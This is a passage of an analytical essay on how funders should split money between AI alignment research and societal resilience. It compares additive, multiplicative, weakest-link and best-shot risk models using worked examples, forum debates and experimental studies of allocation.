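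A funder can also quickly outgrow the advice for small donors. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 and has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience together. In 2024 it could reasonably have looked for the single best place for its next grant, but with billions to spend, it has to consider how its own grants change the returns.

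### The exchange over "When causes multiply"

Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, debated on their forum in 2018 whether multiplicative models should change how they choose between causes. In *When causes multiply*, D_M_x (2018) argued that effective altruists usually treat causes as additive and so look for the one with the highest impact per dollar. D_M_x wrote that if the effects multiply, funders should divide resources in proportion to the causes' output elasticities (the percentage gain in the outcome from 1% more of each input).

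The post uses the Cobb–Douglas production function, which economists first applied to labour and capital:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *C*^β

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *C* is capital, *A* covers everything else, and α and β are the two elasticities. An extra unit of labour raises output by α*Y*/*L*, and an extra unit of capital raises it by β*Y*/*C*. These gains are equal when *L*/*C* = α/β. If labour's elasticity is 1 and capital's is 0.1, labour should get ten times as much money as capital.

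One commenter asked whether splitting money in proportion to elasticities differs from ordinary arguments about marginal impact. At the best split, it does not. An input's elasticity is its marginal return multiplied by the amount spent on it and divided by the outcome, so when marginal returns are equal, spending is in proportion to the elasticities. This holds for additive models as well. At our split of 1.6 to 8.4, the elasticities of risk are in the same ratio. In the Cobb–Douglas form, elasticities never change, so knowing them is enough to find the best split. In most other models they change with spending, and D_M_x says the rule then shows only which cause most needs more money now.

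The same commenter also doubted that multiplication would matter much in extreme cases. If one cause had an elasticity 100,000 times as high as another's, the proportional rule would give the second cause only one dollar in every 100,001. In the longer thread under *When causes multiply*, the author answers that a donor has to compare the ideal ratio with what people already spend, so if the first cause already received a million times as much money as the second, the next donation should go to the second.

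D_M_x concedes in the post that where the existing pools of money are very large, effective altruists can hardly change the ratio, so the exercise will often point to a single cause and "act additive after all". Multiplication matters more for choices they can control, such as whether their community should recruit new people or develop the ones it has.

The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with this distinction and gave the example of cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Civilisation would be more likely to survive and benefit from the lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, but the value of those donations would rise by only a fraction of a percent. Shulman considered such a cut an enormous achievement, so if even that barely changes the value of the other cause, the interaction can't matter much to the allocation. He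 thought diminishing returns were much more important, because the cost of removing each further percentage point of risk is likely to grow many times over. He did expect effects across causes within the effective altruism community, for instance if work on one cause produced knowledge or a reputation that helped another.

D_M_x, who wrote the post, agreed in a reply the next day that it should perhaps have discussed particular interventions more and whole causes less. D_M_x still thought it useful to consider such interactions even when they don't change the decision.

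Shulman's argument is convincing for the causes he compared, but whether it applies to alignment and resilience depends on the structure of the model. In his example, the value of malaria nets depends on the probability of *survival*, so raising that probability from 90% to 91% increases their value by about 1.1%. The value of a backup defence depends on the probability of *failure*, *p*, so if alignment work lowers *p* from 10% to 9%, that value falls by 10%. A donor too small to change *p* noticeably can still ignore this interaction, but a government or a large foundation can't.

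### When other funders respond

The small-donor advice assumes that nobody else changes their plans. Philip Trammell, an economist, raised this problem in a comment on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, by Cook and Corlouer (2022), which models how fast funders should spend on AI risk. He thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget, provided others, such as AI developers, behaved the same way whatever that person did. He argued that a funder who controls only part of the budget faces a game with the other funders, and that the problem soon becomes intractable as the modeller adds complications.

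Kalai and Kalai (2001) describe a simple game in which one spouse wants 10% of the couple's joint income to go to charity and the other wants 8%. The first ends up donating the full 10% and the second donates nothing, although they nearly agree on the amount.

The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose two funders have 5 units each and both use the additive model with diminishing-percentage curves. The first thinks the probability of alignment failure starts at 0.2, as in our example, and wants 1.6 of their combined 10 units to go to alignment. The second thinks it starts at 0.3 and wants 3.1. In equilibrium, the second funder gives 3.1 units to alignment and 1.9 to resilience. That is more alignment spending than the first funder wants, so the first gives all 5 of its units to resilience. An observer might conclude that the first funder thinks alignment is worthless, even though it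 wants 1.6 units spent on it.

If the first funder instead copied its ideal split for the field and put 0.8 of its 5 units into alignment, the second would move 0.8 units of its own money to resilience, and the totals would stay the same. A gift's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to its effect when another large funder is adjusting to it. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) finds a similar polarisation over time. In the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later.

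Funders may also hide their intentions. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes two donors willing to fill the same gap in a charity's budget. Each has a reason to give nothing if it learns that the other plans to pay, so neither has an incentive to be honest about its plans. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (2023) proposes a way to combine individual donors' wishes with central coordination, but only for donors with Leontief preferences, who judge an allocation by the charity that is worst funded relative to the proportions they want.

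Many models have no game because they assume a single decision-maker. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, for example, treats all donors to AI safety research as one body that sets one spending rate. Cook called Trammell's objection fair but thought the simplification worked well enough for the AI risk community. His reasons were that its members share the goal of avoiding an existential catastrophe and that, he guessed, their work did not much change how AI laboratories behave.

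That defence is weaker for a split between alignment and resilience. Governments fund biodefence partly because of natural epidemics, so their goals aren't the same as those of people who fund alignment research. OpenAI is an AI developer as well as a large funder of cyber defence, and it could respond to outside money for alignment or resilience by changing what it spends on its own safety research.

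## When does a multiplicative model recommend splitting?

A planner with enough money to change *p* or *q* noticeably has to account for how the two combine. If catastrophe requires both protections to fail (the parallel structure), the planner minimises *pq*. If either failure is enough (the series structure), the planner maximises the probability of survival, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The difference between the models matters from the first unit of spending. With the straight-line curves in our example, the first unit of alignment takes 1 point off *p* and the first unit of resilience takes 2.5 points off *q*. In the parallel model, a point off *p* lowers the risk by 0.5 points, because the defences fail half the time, and a point off *q* lowers it by 0.2, so either unit removes half a point of risk. In the series model, a point off *p* still adds 0.5 points to the probability of survival, because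 survival also requires the defences to hold, but a point off *q* adds 0.8. The unit of resilience therefore adds 2 points, four times as much as the unit of alignment.

### When catastrophe requires both failures

Minimising *pq* is the same as minimising its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

ln *p*(*a*) + ln *q*(10 − *a*)

The slope of ln *p* is *p*′/*p*, the proportional change in *p* from a little more spending. By the same argument as in the additive model, these rates must be equal at a best split that funds both options:

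−*p*′(*a*)/*p*(*a*) = −*q*′(*r*)/*q*(*r*)

The additive model compares the percentage points of risk that spending removes, while the parallel model compares the percentage of the remaining risk that it removes. In our example, each curve is a starting probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on spending. The two starting probabilities multiply to 0.1 however we split the money, so they don't affect which split is best. Resilience's higher starting probability of failure, which favoured it in the additive model, therefore gives it no advantage here.

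Equal rates can mark the worst split as well as the best. To tell which, the planner looks at how the rates change with spending, which is the second derivative of the logarithm of risk:

(ln *p*)″(*a*) + (ln *q*)″(*r*)

A split where the rates are equal is better than nearby splits if this sum is positive and worse if it is negative, in which case the planner should move away from it in either direction. A curve is log-convex if its logarithm has a positive second derivative, which means that each further unit of spending removes a smaller percentage of the remaining probability. When both curves are log-convex throughout, a split with equal rates is the single best allocation.

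| Our example, with risk *pq* | Straight-line | Constant-percentage | Diminishing-percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with all ten units on either option | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Risk at an even split | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Second derivative of ln(*pq*) at an even split | −0.0089 | 0 | 0.0089 |
| Units needed for the first, second and third halving of *p* | 10, 5, 2.5 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 40 |
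| Best allocation | All on either one | Any | Even split |

All three columns use the same product and the same end points, but the best choice is to specialise in the first, any split is equally good in the second, and an even split is best in the third. Knowing that a model is multiplicative and has a parallel structure is therefore not enough to tell whether it recommends splitting.

With straight-line returns, the planner ends up at one extreme or the other, even though each unit always removes the same number of points from its own probability. Moving one unit from resilience to alignment, starting from the even split, lowers *p* from 0.15 to 0.14 and raises *q* from 0.375 to 0.40, so the risk drops from 5.625% to 5.6%. Moving a second unit lowers it to 5.525%, a drop three times as large. Each transfer leaves the defences with fewer alignment failures to deal with, which makes them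 less important and the next transfer more attractive. Transfers from alignment to resilience build on each other in the same way.

On the constant-percentage curves, all splits are equally good only if a unit of alignment removes exactly the same percentage as a unit of resilience. If halving *p* took 9 units instead of 10, every unit of alignment would remove a larger percentage than any unit of resilience, so alignment should get the whole budget, however large it was. On the diminishing-percentage curves, the same change would only move the best split from 5 units each to 5.5 for alignment and 4.5 for resilience.

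### Which kind of diminishing returns is needed

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues model extinction risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of three layers of defence, and conclude that a planner with a large enough budget should fund all three. They argue that marginal returns diminish, so after the easy gains in one layer, another becomes equally cost-effective. But diminishing returns alone don't support their conclusion, because the constant-percentage curve also has diminishing returns in percentage points and gives no reason to split.

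Their advice is to ask which probability a planner can halve the most times, and whether to split does depend on how the cost of successive halvings changes. Splitting pays if each halving costs more than the last, as on our diminishing-percentage curve, where the first costs 10 units, the second 20 and the third 40. On the straight line, each halving costs half as much as the one before, so a planner who has started on one protection should keep spending on it.

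Returns can even diminish in points while they increase in percentages. Replace both curves in our example with

*p* = 0.2(1 − 0.0293*a*)² and *q* = 0.5(1 − 0.0293*r*)²

Spending the full budget on either alignment or resilience still halves the corresponding probability. The planner should specialise, because an even split leaves a risk of 0.053, while spending everything on one leaves 0.050. This is true even though the return on alignment falls steadily, from 1.17 points per unit at the start to 0.83 at the end, which most people would call diminishing returns.

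Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are right that the size of the budget matters, and the diminishing-percentage curves show how large it must be. If the first halving of *p* costs *h* units and the first halving of *q* costs *k*, the proportional rates are 1/(*h* + *a*) and 1/(*k* + *r*), so at a best split that funds both

*h* + *a* = *k* + *r*

The planner funds both alignment and resilience only if the budget is larger than the difference between *h* and *k*. In our example, *h* and *k* are both 10, so the planner should split even a tiny budget. If the first halving of *q* cost 20 units or more and the first halving of *p* still cost 10, a planner with 10 units should spend them all on alignment.

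The two curves don't both have to be log-convex, because the condition applies to the sum of their second derivatives. If alignment follows the diminishing-percentage curve and resilience the constant-percentage one, the best split is 4.4 units for alignment and 5.6 for resilience, which leaves a risk of 0.047. If alignment follows the straight line and resilience the diminishing-percentage curve, the second derivatives happen to cancel exactly, and every division of the ten units leaves a risk of 0.050. A planner therefore needs to know the shape of both curves to tell whether to split.

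Researchers who study spending on cybersecurity have met the same condition. The Gordon–Loeb model, published in 2002, asks how much an organisation should spend to make attacks on its computer systems less likely to succeed. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, extend it to attacks that come in bursts, and they restate its two formulas for the probability that an attack gets through. If *v* is that probability before any new spending, *z* is the amount spent, and *k* and *b* are positive constants, the formulas are

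*v*/(1 + *kz*)^*b* and *v*^(1 + *kz*)

The first formula is always log-convex. With *v* at 0.2, *k* at 0.1 and *b* at 1, it is our diminishing-percentage curve for alignment. The second removes a constant percentage per unit, but that percentage is larger when *v* is smaller. If we used it for both protections with *k* at 0.1, spending ten units on alignment would cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.04, while spending them on resilience would cut *q* only from 0.5 to 0.25. The parallel model would then recommend spending everything on alignment, for a risk of 0.02, compared with 0.05 if everything went to resilience. Anyone who uses this formula for both protections assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the one that already works better is also easier to improve.

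Gordon and Loeb showed that under either formula the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that this limit holds whenever the breach probability is log-convex in spending. The limit applies to total spending on one protection, not to how money is divided between two. It also doesn't show that real breach probabilities are log-convex. As Callegaro and colleagues describe them, Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions require only diminishing returns in points, and the squared curves above meet that requirement over our whole budget.

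All of this assumes that *q* depends only on resilience spending. In the earlier case, crude and subtle alignment failures are equally common, and the defences miss 20% of the crude ones and 80% of the subtle ones. Alignment work removes the crude failures first, but these contribute only 2 of the 10 points of risk. If spending the full budget on resilience halves both miss rates, and the diminishing-percentage curves stay the same, alignment spending initially reduces risk at a rate of 4% per unit instead of 10%, while even the tenth unit of resilience removes about 5%. The best allocation is then all resilience, with a risk of 0.050, compared with 0.058 for the even split that was best before. Log-convexity of *p*(*a*) alone is therefore not a safe guide to splitting if spending also changes which failures are left.

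### When either failure is enough

In the series model the planner wants both protections to hold. Elga and colleagues solve this problem for any number of independent risks, assuming straight-line returns and a budget too small to eliminate any risk completely. For two risks, let *s* be the probability of surviving each one without new spending, *b* the increase in that probability per unit of money, and *x* the amount spent. Elga and colleagues call *b* the risk's addressability. The probability of surviving both is

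(*s*₁ + *b*₁*x*₁)(*s*₂ + *b*₂*x*₂)

Take logarithms again. A little more money for the first risk raises the logarithm of survival at the rate *b*₁/(*s*₁ + *b*₁*x*₁), which is the same as 1/(*s*₁/*b*₁ + *x*₁). At a best allocation that funds both, the rates are equal, so

*s*₁/*b*₁ + *x*₁ = *s*₂/*b*₂ + *x*₂

Elga and colleagues call the ratio *s*/*b* the "complacency" of a risk, and we can write it as *c*. It is high if survival is already likely or if money does little to improve it, and in either case the risk deserves less. If the budget is *T*, the solution for two risks is

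*x*₁ = *T*/2 + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/2

Each risk gets half the budget, plus half the difference in complacency for the risk with lower complacency and minus the same amount for the other. If the formula gives one risk more than the whole budget, that risk gets everything. With more than two risks, the planner first spends on the risk with the lowest complacency until its *c* + *x* equals the second-lowest complacency, then spends equally on those two until *c* + *x* for each equals the third-lowest, and so on until the money runs out. The equation has the same form as the one for the diminishing-percentage curves in the parallel model, with complacency in place of the cost of the first halving.

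If two risks each have a survival probability of 0.5 that rises by 0.025 per unit of spending, both have a complacency of 20. The planner splits ten units evenly, which makes the probability of surviving both risks 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.391, compared with 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 if all ten units go to one risk. If the second risk instead had a survival probability of 0.6, its complacency would be 24, and the best split would be 7 units on the first risk and 3 on the second.

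Our example is far less balanced. Alignment holds with probability 0.8 and gains 0.01 per unit, so its complacency is 80, while resilience again has a complacency of 20. The difference of 60 is six times the budget, so everything goes to resilience. The probability of survival is then 0.60, compared with 0.53 for an even split. Alignment would get nothing until the budget exceeded 60 units, but if gains stay linear, 20 units spent on resilience bring *q* to zero, so the planner should reach that point before spending anything on alignment.

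If returns are straight lines, splitting can be best in the series model but never in the parallel one. The logarithm of a straight line always bends downwards, whether the line rises or falls. In the series model, the planner wants the highest sum of two such logarithms, which tends to be in the middle, while in the parallel model the planner wants the lowest, which is at an end. The series model therefore needs a weaker condition than log-convexity, namely that neither protection has increasing returns in percentage points. A split with equal rates then can't be the worst one, though an extreme may still be best.

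| Our example, with risk 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) | Straight-line | Constant-percentage | Diminishing-percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with everything on alignment | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Risk at an even split | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| Risk with everything on resilience | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Best split, alignment to resilience | 0 : 10 | 0 : 10 | 1.2 : 8.8 |
| Risk at the best split | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.397 |

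The additive model made almost the same recommendations. It also gave everything to resilience on the first two curves, and it put 1.6 units into alignment on the third. The two models become more alike as the risks shrink. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this with Elga as an objection to the paper, arguing that if no risk exceeds about 10%, the gain in survival is roughly the sum of the reductions in each risk, so a funder who ignores diminishing returns should put all the money where it removes the most percentage points per dollar. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that if one risk has a survival probability of 90% and another 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. With 80% instead of 90%, it is worth about 24% more.

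That approximation works only for the series model. In the parallel model, a sum doesn't approximate *pq*, however small the probabilities are. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.05, halving either one halves the risk, although halving *p* lowers it by 1 percentage point and halving *q* lowers it by 2.5. A planner who added the probabilities because both were small would wrongly conclude that halving *q* was worth two and a half times as much as halving *p*.

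Cobb–Douglas, a member of the constant-elasticity family, is also multiplicative, but it multiplies amounts of spending rather than probabilities. Unlike the two probability models, it always recommends funding both inputs, because output is zero if either gets no money.

### How people divide such budgets

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people find the best allocation in the series model without help. They ran two experiments with 2,072 participants in total after exclusions. In the first, in November 2023, 783 Americans from an online research panel finished and passed an attention check. Each person played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three possible disasters. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. The goal was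 to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each participant did six of 120 such tasks.

Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is zero if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants responded fairly well to addressability, giving more to the risks that money reduced more, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

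A rule of thumb that treats baseline survival and addressability as separate considerations, instead of taking their ratio, matched the average answers better than the optimal model did, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.74. The rule's weight on survival was 3.63 when the researchers fitted it to the best allocations, but only 0.97 when they fitted it to participants' answers. The weights on addressability were closer, at 2.98 and 2.39. A model that adds up survival probabilities, and so gives the whole budget to the most addressable risk, also described the answers poorly.

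The size of the entropy gap depends on the study's design. Elga and colleagues chose the tasks so that the best answers would range from everything on one risk to an equal three-way division. People who lean towards equal shares will be wrong more often on such a set than on one where most of the best answers are close to equal. The comparison also appears to use the average allocation for each task, and averaging makes allocations look more even than they were. If half the participants gave everything to one disaster and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split that nobody had chosen. Some of the difference between 1.03 and 0.83 may come from this averaging.

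The survival probabilities were also extreme. The researchers drew them from between 1% and 99%, and the forum commenter pointed out that humanity starts with a chance of survival below 0.1% in the example illustrating the task. Baseline survival matters a great deal in that example, but it would matter much less to a funder who thought each risk was below 10%.

The second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether different wording would bring people's allocations closer to the optimum. It used the same 120 tasks but described the effect of money as an increase in the chance of avoiding a disaster. One group of 797 people saw the probabilities of avoidance with and without the full budget. A second group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that probability, which contains the same information as the ratio in the allocation rule. The optimal model fitted worse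 than before, with a correlation of 0.52 in both groups, and the average allocations correlated with those in the first experiment at 0.83 and 0.90. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

A test of the difference in mean allocations between the versions gave a *p*-value of 1.00, but this is uninformative because the three shares always add up to the whole budget, so the mean share is one third however people divide it. The correlations are better evidence that the wording made little difference, as is a separate regression that accounts for the fixed total and also showed no significant effect.

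People tend to favor strengthening the weaker of two protections, even when strengthening the other would help just as much. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) found this preference in nine experiments with 3,653 participants, using cases in which success requires two independent events. If the chances of those events are 20% and 40%, raising the first to 35% or the second to 70% gives the same 14% chance of success, but participants tended to prefer improvements of the first kind.

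In one experiment, 252 participants could improve their odds of winning a small bonus by typing letters repeatedly. They agreed to type 59% of the time when it improved the less likely of the two requirements for winning and 49% of the time when it improved the more likely one, although the benefit was the same. In another experiment, participants still favoured the less likely requirement when improving the other would have helped more. Among 67 managers who imagined developing sensors and navigation software for a self-driving car, 87% chose to help the team that was less likely to finish.

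Differences in the task may explain the conflict. Lewis and colleagues mostly offered people a single improvement to one of two requirements, while Elga and colleagues let people divide a sum among three risks. A preference for balance could produce both results, since it would lead people to give each risk a similar share of the money, leaving too little for the worst one, but to improve whichever requirement had the lower probability. Lewis and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that people were trying to balance the probabilities, though they think people focus on the worst obstacle because it feels like the biggest problem.

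The experiments give little reason to think an even split is right just because it feels prudent. In the first set, people split evenly even when the best allocation was lopsided, and asking the question differently produced a different bias. Nearly all the participants were laypeople. Both papers also cover only the series structure, so they don't show how people would divide money between a protection and its backup. In our example of the parallel model, an even split is the best allocation with diminishing percentages but the wrong one with straight lines.

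Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. They did not test this, but Lewis and colleagues tested something similar. People were still biased towards improving the less likely requirement when they were shown the overall chance of success that an improvement would produce, but not when they chose between two complete lotteries. Among participants who chose which requirement to improve, 64% picked the less likely one, compared with 50% of those who saw the same options as complete lotteries.

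A planning committee could therefore compare whole budgets for alignment and resilience, but someone would first have to choose the model structure used to calculate each budget's risk reduction. In our example with linear returns, the series model gives reductions of 5.0 percentage points for the all-alignment budget, 13.1 for the even split and 20.0 for the all-resilience budget. The parallel model gives reductions of 5.0, 4.4 and 5.0 points, respectively.

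## What follows if the weaker of the two decides the outcome?

The series model with independent failures gives each protection some value, however weak the other is. In the weakest-link form, where the failures overlap fully, the probability of survival is the smaller of 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, so only the weaker protection counts. This form is also the limit of the constant-elasticity family when neither input can replace the other.

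In our example with diminishing-percentage curves, resilience gets the whole budget of ten units. The defences are still the weaker protection at the end, with *q* at 0.25, so even the last unit of resilience reduces the risk and a unit of alignment would not. The gap closes only after 15 units. A planner with more than that should fund both and keep the two probabilities equal:

0.2/(1 + *a*/10) = 0.5/(1 + *r*/10)

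With a budget of 30, equalising the two protections means spending about 4.3 units on alignment and 25.7 on resilience, for a risk of 0.14. An even split would bring *p* down to 0.08 but leave *q* at 0.20, so the risk would be 0.20.

The marginal returns differ at the best split, which is 4.3 units for alignment and 25.7 for resilience. One more unit of alignment would take about 0.98 points off *p*, while one more unit of resilience would take only 0.39 off *q*. In the additive model, that would be a reason to move money to alignment. Here, the move would raise *q* and therefore the risk.

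Whether to split doesn't depend on diminishing returns either. As money moves from resilience to alignment, *p* falls and *q* rises, so they are equal at no more than one split, whatever the shape of the curves. If they are never equal within the budget, everything goes to the weaker protection. On all three of our curves, resilience gets all ten units. *p* and *q* become equal after 12 units on the straight line, 13.2 on the constant-percentage curve and 15 on the diminishing-percentage curve. After that, the shape does affect alignment's share of any further money, which is 71% on the straight line, 50% on the constant-percentage curve and 29% on the diminishing-percentage curve.

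In the best-shot form, where the risk is the smaller of *p* and *q*, the whole budget of ten goes to alignment, which lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.10. Spending all ten units on resilience would not lower the risk, because *q* would still be above 0.20.

| Our example, diminishing-percentage curves | Weakest-link risk | Best-shot risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, all on alignment | 0.500 | 0.100 |
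| 10 units, even split | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 10 units, all on resilience | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 30 units, all on alignment | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 30 units, even split | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 30 units, 4.3 : 25.7 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 30 units, all on resilience | 0.200 | 0.125 |

A larger budget leads to a split in the weakest-link form but never in the best-shot form, because money spent on the second-best protection is always wasted there. The planner only has to compare spending everything on alignment with spending everything on resilience. With ten units, resilience would be the better choice if its first halving cost less than 2.5 units instead of 10, because the full budget would then bring *q* below 0.1.

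### When different people pay for each protection

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the two forms in a 1983 paper about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. He was interested in separate contributors rather than a single planner. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island once it rises above the lowest dyke.

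Nobody on Anarchia gains by building higher than a neighbour. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), which corrects one of the original diagrams, shows that each of two contributors matches the other up to the most they would ever choose to pay for. Hirshleifer expects them to settle at the limit of the less willing one. The efficient amount is somewhat higher, but beyond that limit one contributor can gain only at the other's expense.

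This limit is only the best of many possible outcomes. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian summarises the 1983 result as a range of equilibria in which the contributors give equal amounts, anywhere from zero to the limit. If both give little, neither has a reason to give more alone.

Suppose that AI developers pay only for alignment, governments pay only for resilience, and each values avoiding a catastrophe at 400 units, so that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 4 units to each. On the diminishing-percentage curves, governments will spend at least 15 units to bring *q* down to 0.20. Both sides could stop there, with developers having spent nothing, or they could keep matching each other's level of protection until governments had spent 34.7 units and developers 7.9, for a risk of 0.112. Every risk level from 0.112 to 0.20 is an equilibrium. If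 the two sides maximised their joint benefit, governments would spend 43.5 units and developers 11.4, and the risk would fall to 0.094.

Varian shows that contributors avoid getting stuck at a low level if one moves first and the other can see its contribution. In our example, developers could spend 7.9 units knowing that governments would then find it worthwhile to spend 34.7. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) reaches a related result for players who commit in advance to a rule for responding to each other. In weakest-link games, the rule that stands out is to match the lowest contribution. Neither solution raises the outcome above the limit set by the less willing side. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when contributors know only their own costs, there are several equilibria and even the best is inefficient.

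Free riding is a greater danger in the best-shot form, because one contributor's effort can make the other's unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest under weakest-link rules and highest under best-shot rules. They report that their experiments, in which people contributed in turn, strongly confirmed this prediction.

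The wrong contributor may also end up paying. Varian says that in the best-shot case only the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will pay, but our example has two equilibria. In one, developers spend 18.3 units and reduce the risk to 0.071. In the other, governments spend 34.7 units and reduce it only to 0.112. Developers could reduce the risk below 0.112, but this would cost them 18.3 units for a benefit worth 16.4, so they spend nothing.

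### When extra alignment is worth nothing

Under a strict minimum, alignment work has no value while resilience is weaker. In our example, the defences fail in half of cases, which is enough to cause a catastrophe, and every alignment failure falls within that half. Preventing an alignment failure therefore doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

A takeover attempt doesn't fit this description, because defences that can stop a misaligned system are a backup if alignment fails. Brooks makes a similar objection to Anarchia. Suppose two residents each own half of a square island. One can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the boundary between the two halves, and stay dry even if the other builds nothing. The lowest dyke on the coast then no longer determines whether everyone floods. Separate protection is more expensive, because it requires dykes five times as long as one side of the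 island, compared with four times for a shared sea wall. People may therefore choose to depend on the shared wall, even though they could protect themselves separately.

Using a minimum is better justified when there is a strategic attacker. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher, the IRA said that it needed to be lucky only once, while she had to be lucky every time. The economists Kovenock and Roberson cite this to argue that a government defending many possible terrorist targets faces a weakest-link problem. If an attacker has one attempt and knows which target is most likely to fall, the chance of a successful attack is exactly that target's probability of falling, even if the targets' failures would be independent. An attacker who could attempt each of two targets would have a higher chance of at least one success.

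But no attacker chooses whether a developer's alignment work succeeds. The argument applies better within resilience, where a hostile person or AI system could look for the least protected hospital, laboratory or power grid. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a similar shift in British bank card fraud. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present, faster than the banks had expected. A pound of resilience spending may do little if it strengthens a sector that attackers can easily avoid, and a smooth curve for *q*(*r*) assumes that someone directs the money to the weakest sectors.

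There may also be a weakest link within alignment. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply Hirshleifer's categories to countries in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring, because unsafe development in any of them could endanger the rest. Research breakthroughs, such as better methods of formally verifying software, are instead best-shot goods that everyone can use once somebody has made them. On this view, alignment money for research should go to whoever is most likely to succeed, while money for adoption should go to the least careful developers. Varian finds that when contributors' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of contributors grows, because the contributor with the highest cost determines how reliable the system is.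 That would make *p* harder to reduce as more companies and countries build advanced AI.

None of this supports a strict minimum between alignment and resilience as a whole, but the advice to specialise doesn't depend on one. Hirshleifer also describes intermediate forms that add the contributions but give less weight to the larger ones. Suppose we score each allocation by the weaker protection's probability of holding plus a fraction *w* of the stronger one's. Setting *w* to 0 gives the weakest-link form, and setting it to 1 gives the additive form. With ten units and diminishing-percentage curves, the best allocation is still all resilience for any *w* up to 0.625. In our example, the best allocation can therefore give alignment nothing even when alignment has considerable value.

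### Errors near the switching point

The advice depends on knowing which protection is weaker, and by how much. With ten units and *p* starting at 0.2, resilience gets everything if *q* starts at 0.4 or more, and alignment gets everything if *q* starts at 0.1 or less. Between these values the best split changes steadily, with five units going to each when *q* starts at 0.2. Estimates of *q* could easily be as far apart as these two thresholds. The planner also has to measure *p* and *q* on the same scale, even though the evidence comes from sources as different as tests of AI models and emergency exercises. In the parallel model with our curves, the starting probabilities don't affect the split.

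Mistakes also raise the risk more than they do in a smooth model. Suppose a planner with 30 units thinks that *q* starts at 0.4 when it really starts at 0.5. In the weakest-link form, the planner gives alignment 6.7 units instead of 4.3, and the risk is 0.15 instead of 0.14. The same mistake in the additive model raises the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. Near the best split of a smooth model, the added risk grows roughly with the square of the error, because a small transfer reduces one risk by almost as much as it raises the other. In the weakest-link form, it grows in direct proportion to the error, because strengthening one protection does not make up for weakening the other.

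For a small donor, the advice can reverse completely. Suppose the field has spent its 30 units in the best way, so that *p* and *q* are both 0.14. A gift to only alignment or only resilience then achieves nothing, so the donor should put two sevenths into alignment and five sevenths into resilience, however small the gift. But if *q* is actually slightly higher than *p*, a small enough gift should all go to resilience, and if *q* is slightly lower, it should all go to alignment.

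A donor who can't tell which protection is weaker should consider how much risk each would remove, not just which is more likely to be weaker. Near this point, a unit of alignment removes 0.98 points of risk if alignment is weaker, and a unit of resilience removes 0.39 if resilience is. When the uncertainty is much larger than the effect of the gift, alignment is the better choice unless the donor is more than about 71% sure that resilience is weaker. Averaging over the uncertainty gives both protections some expected value, which removes the sudden reversal.

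Böhme and Moore study a defender in a similar position. The defender faces 25 possible attacks and has only estimates of how much each would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs and always picks the cheapest. If the defender must buy all its defences at the start, it does best to buy 11 with no uncertainty, 12 with moderate uncertainty and none with high uncertainty. If it can add defences after each attack, the best starting numbers are 11, 9 and 7 for the same three levels of uncertainty. At moderate uncertainty, waiting allows attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but it raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%, because the defender learns from the attacks where the money is needed.

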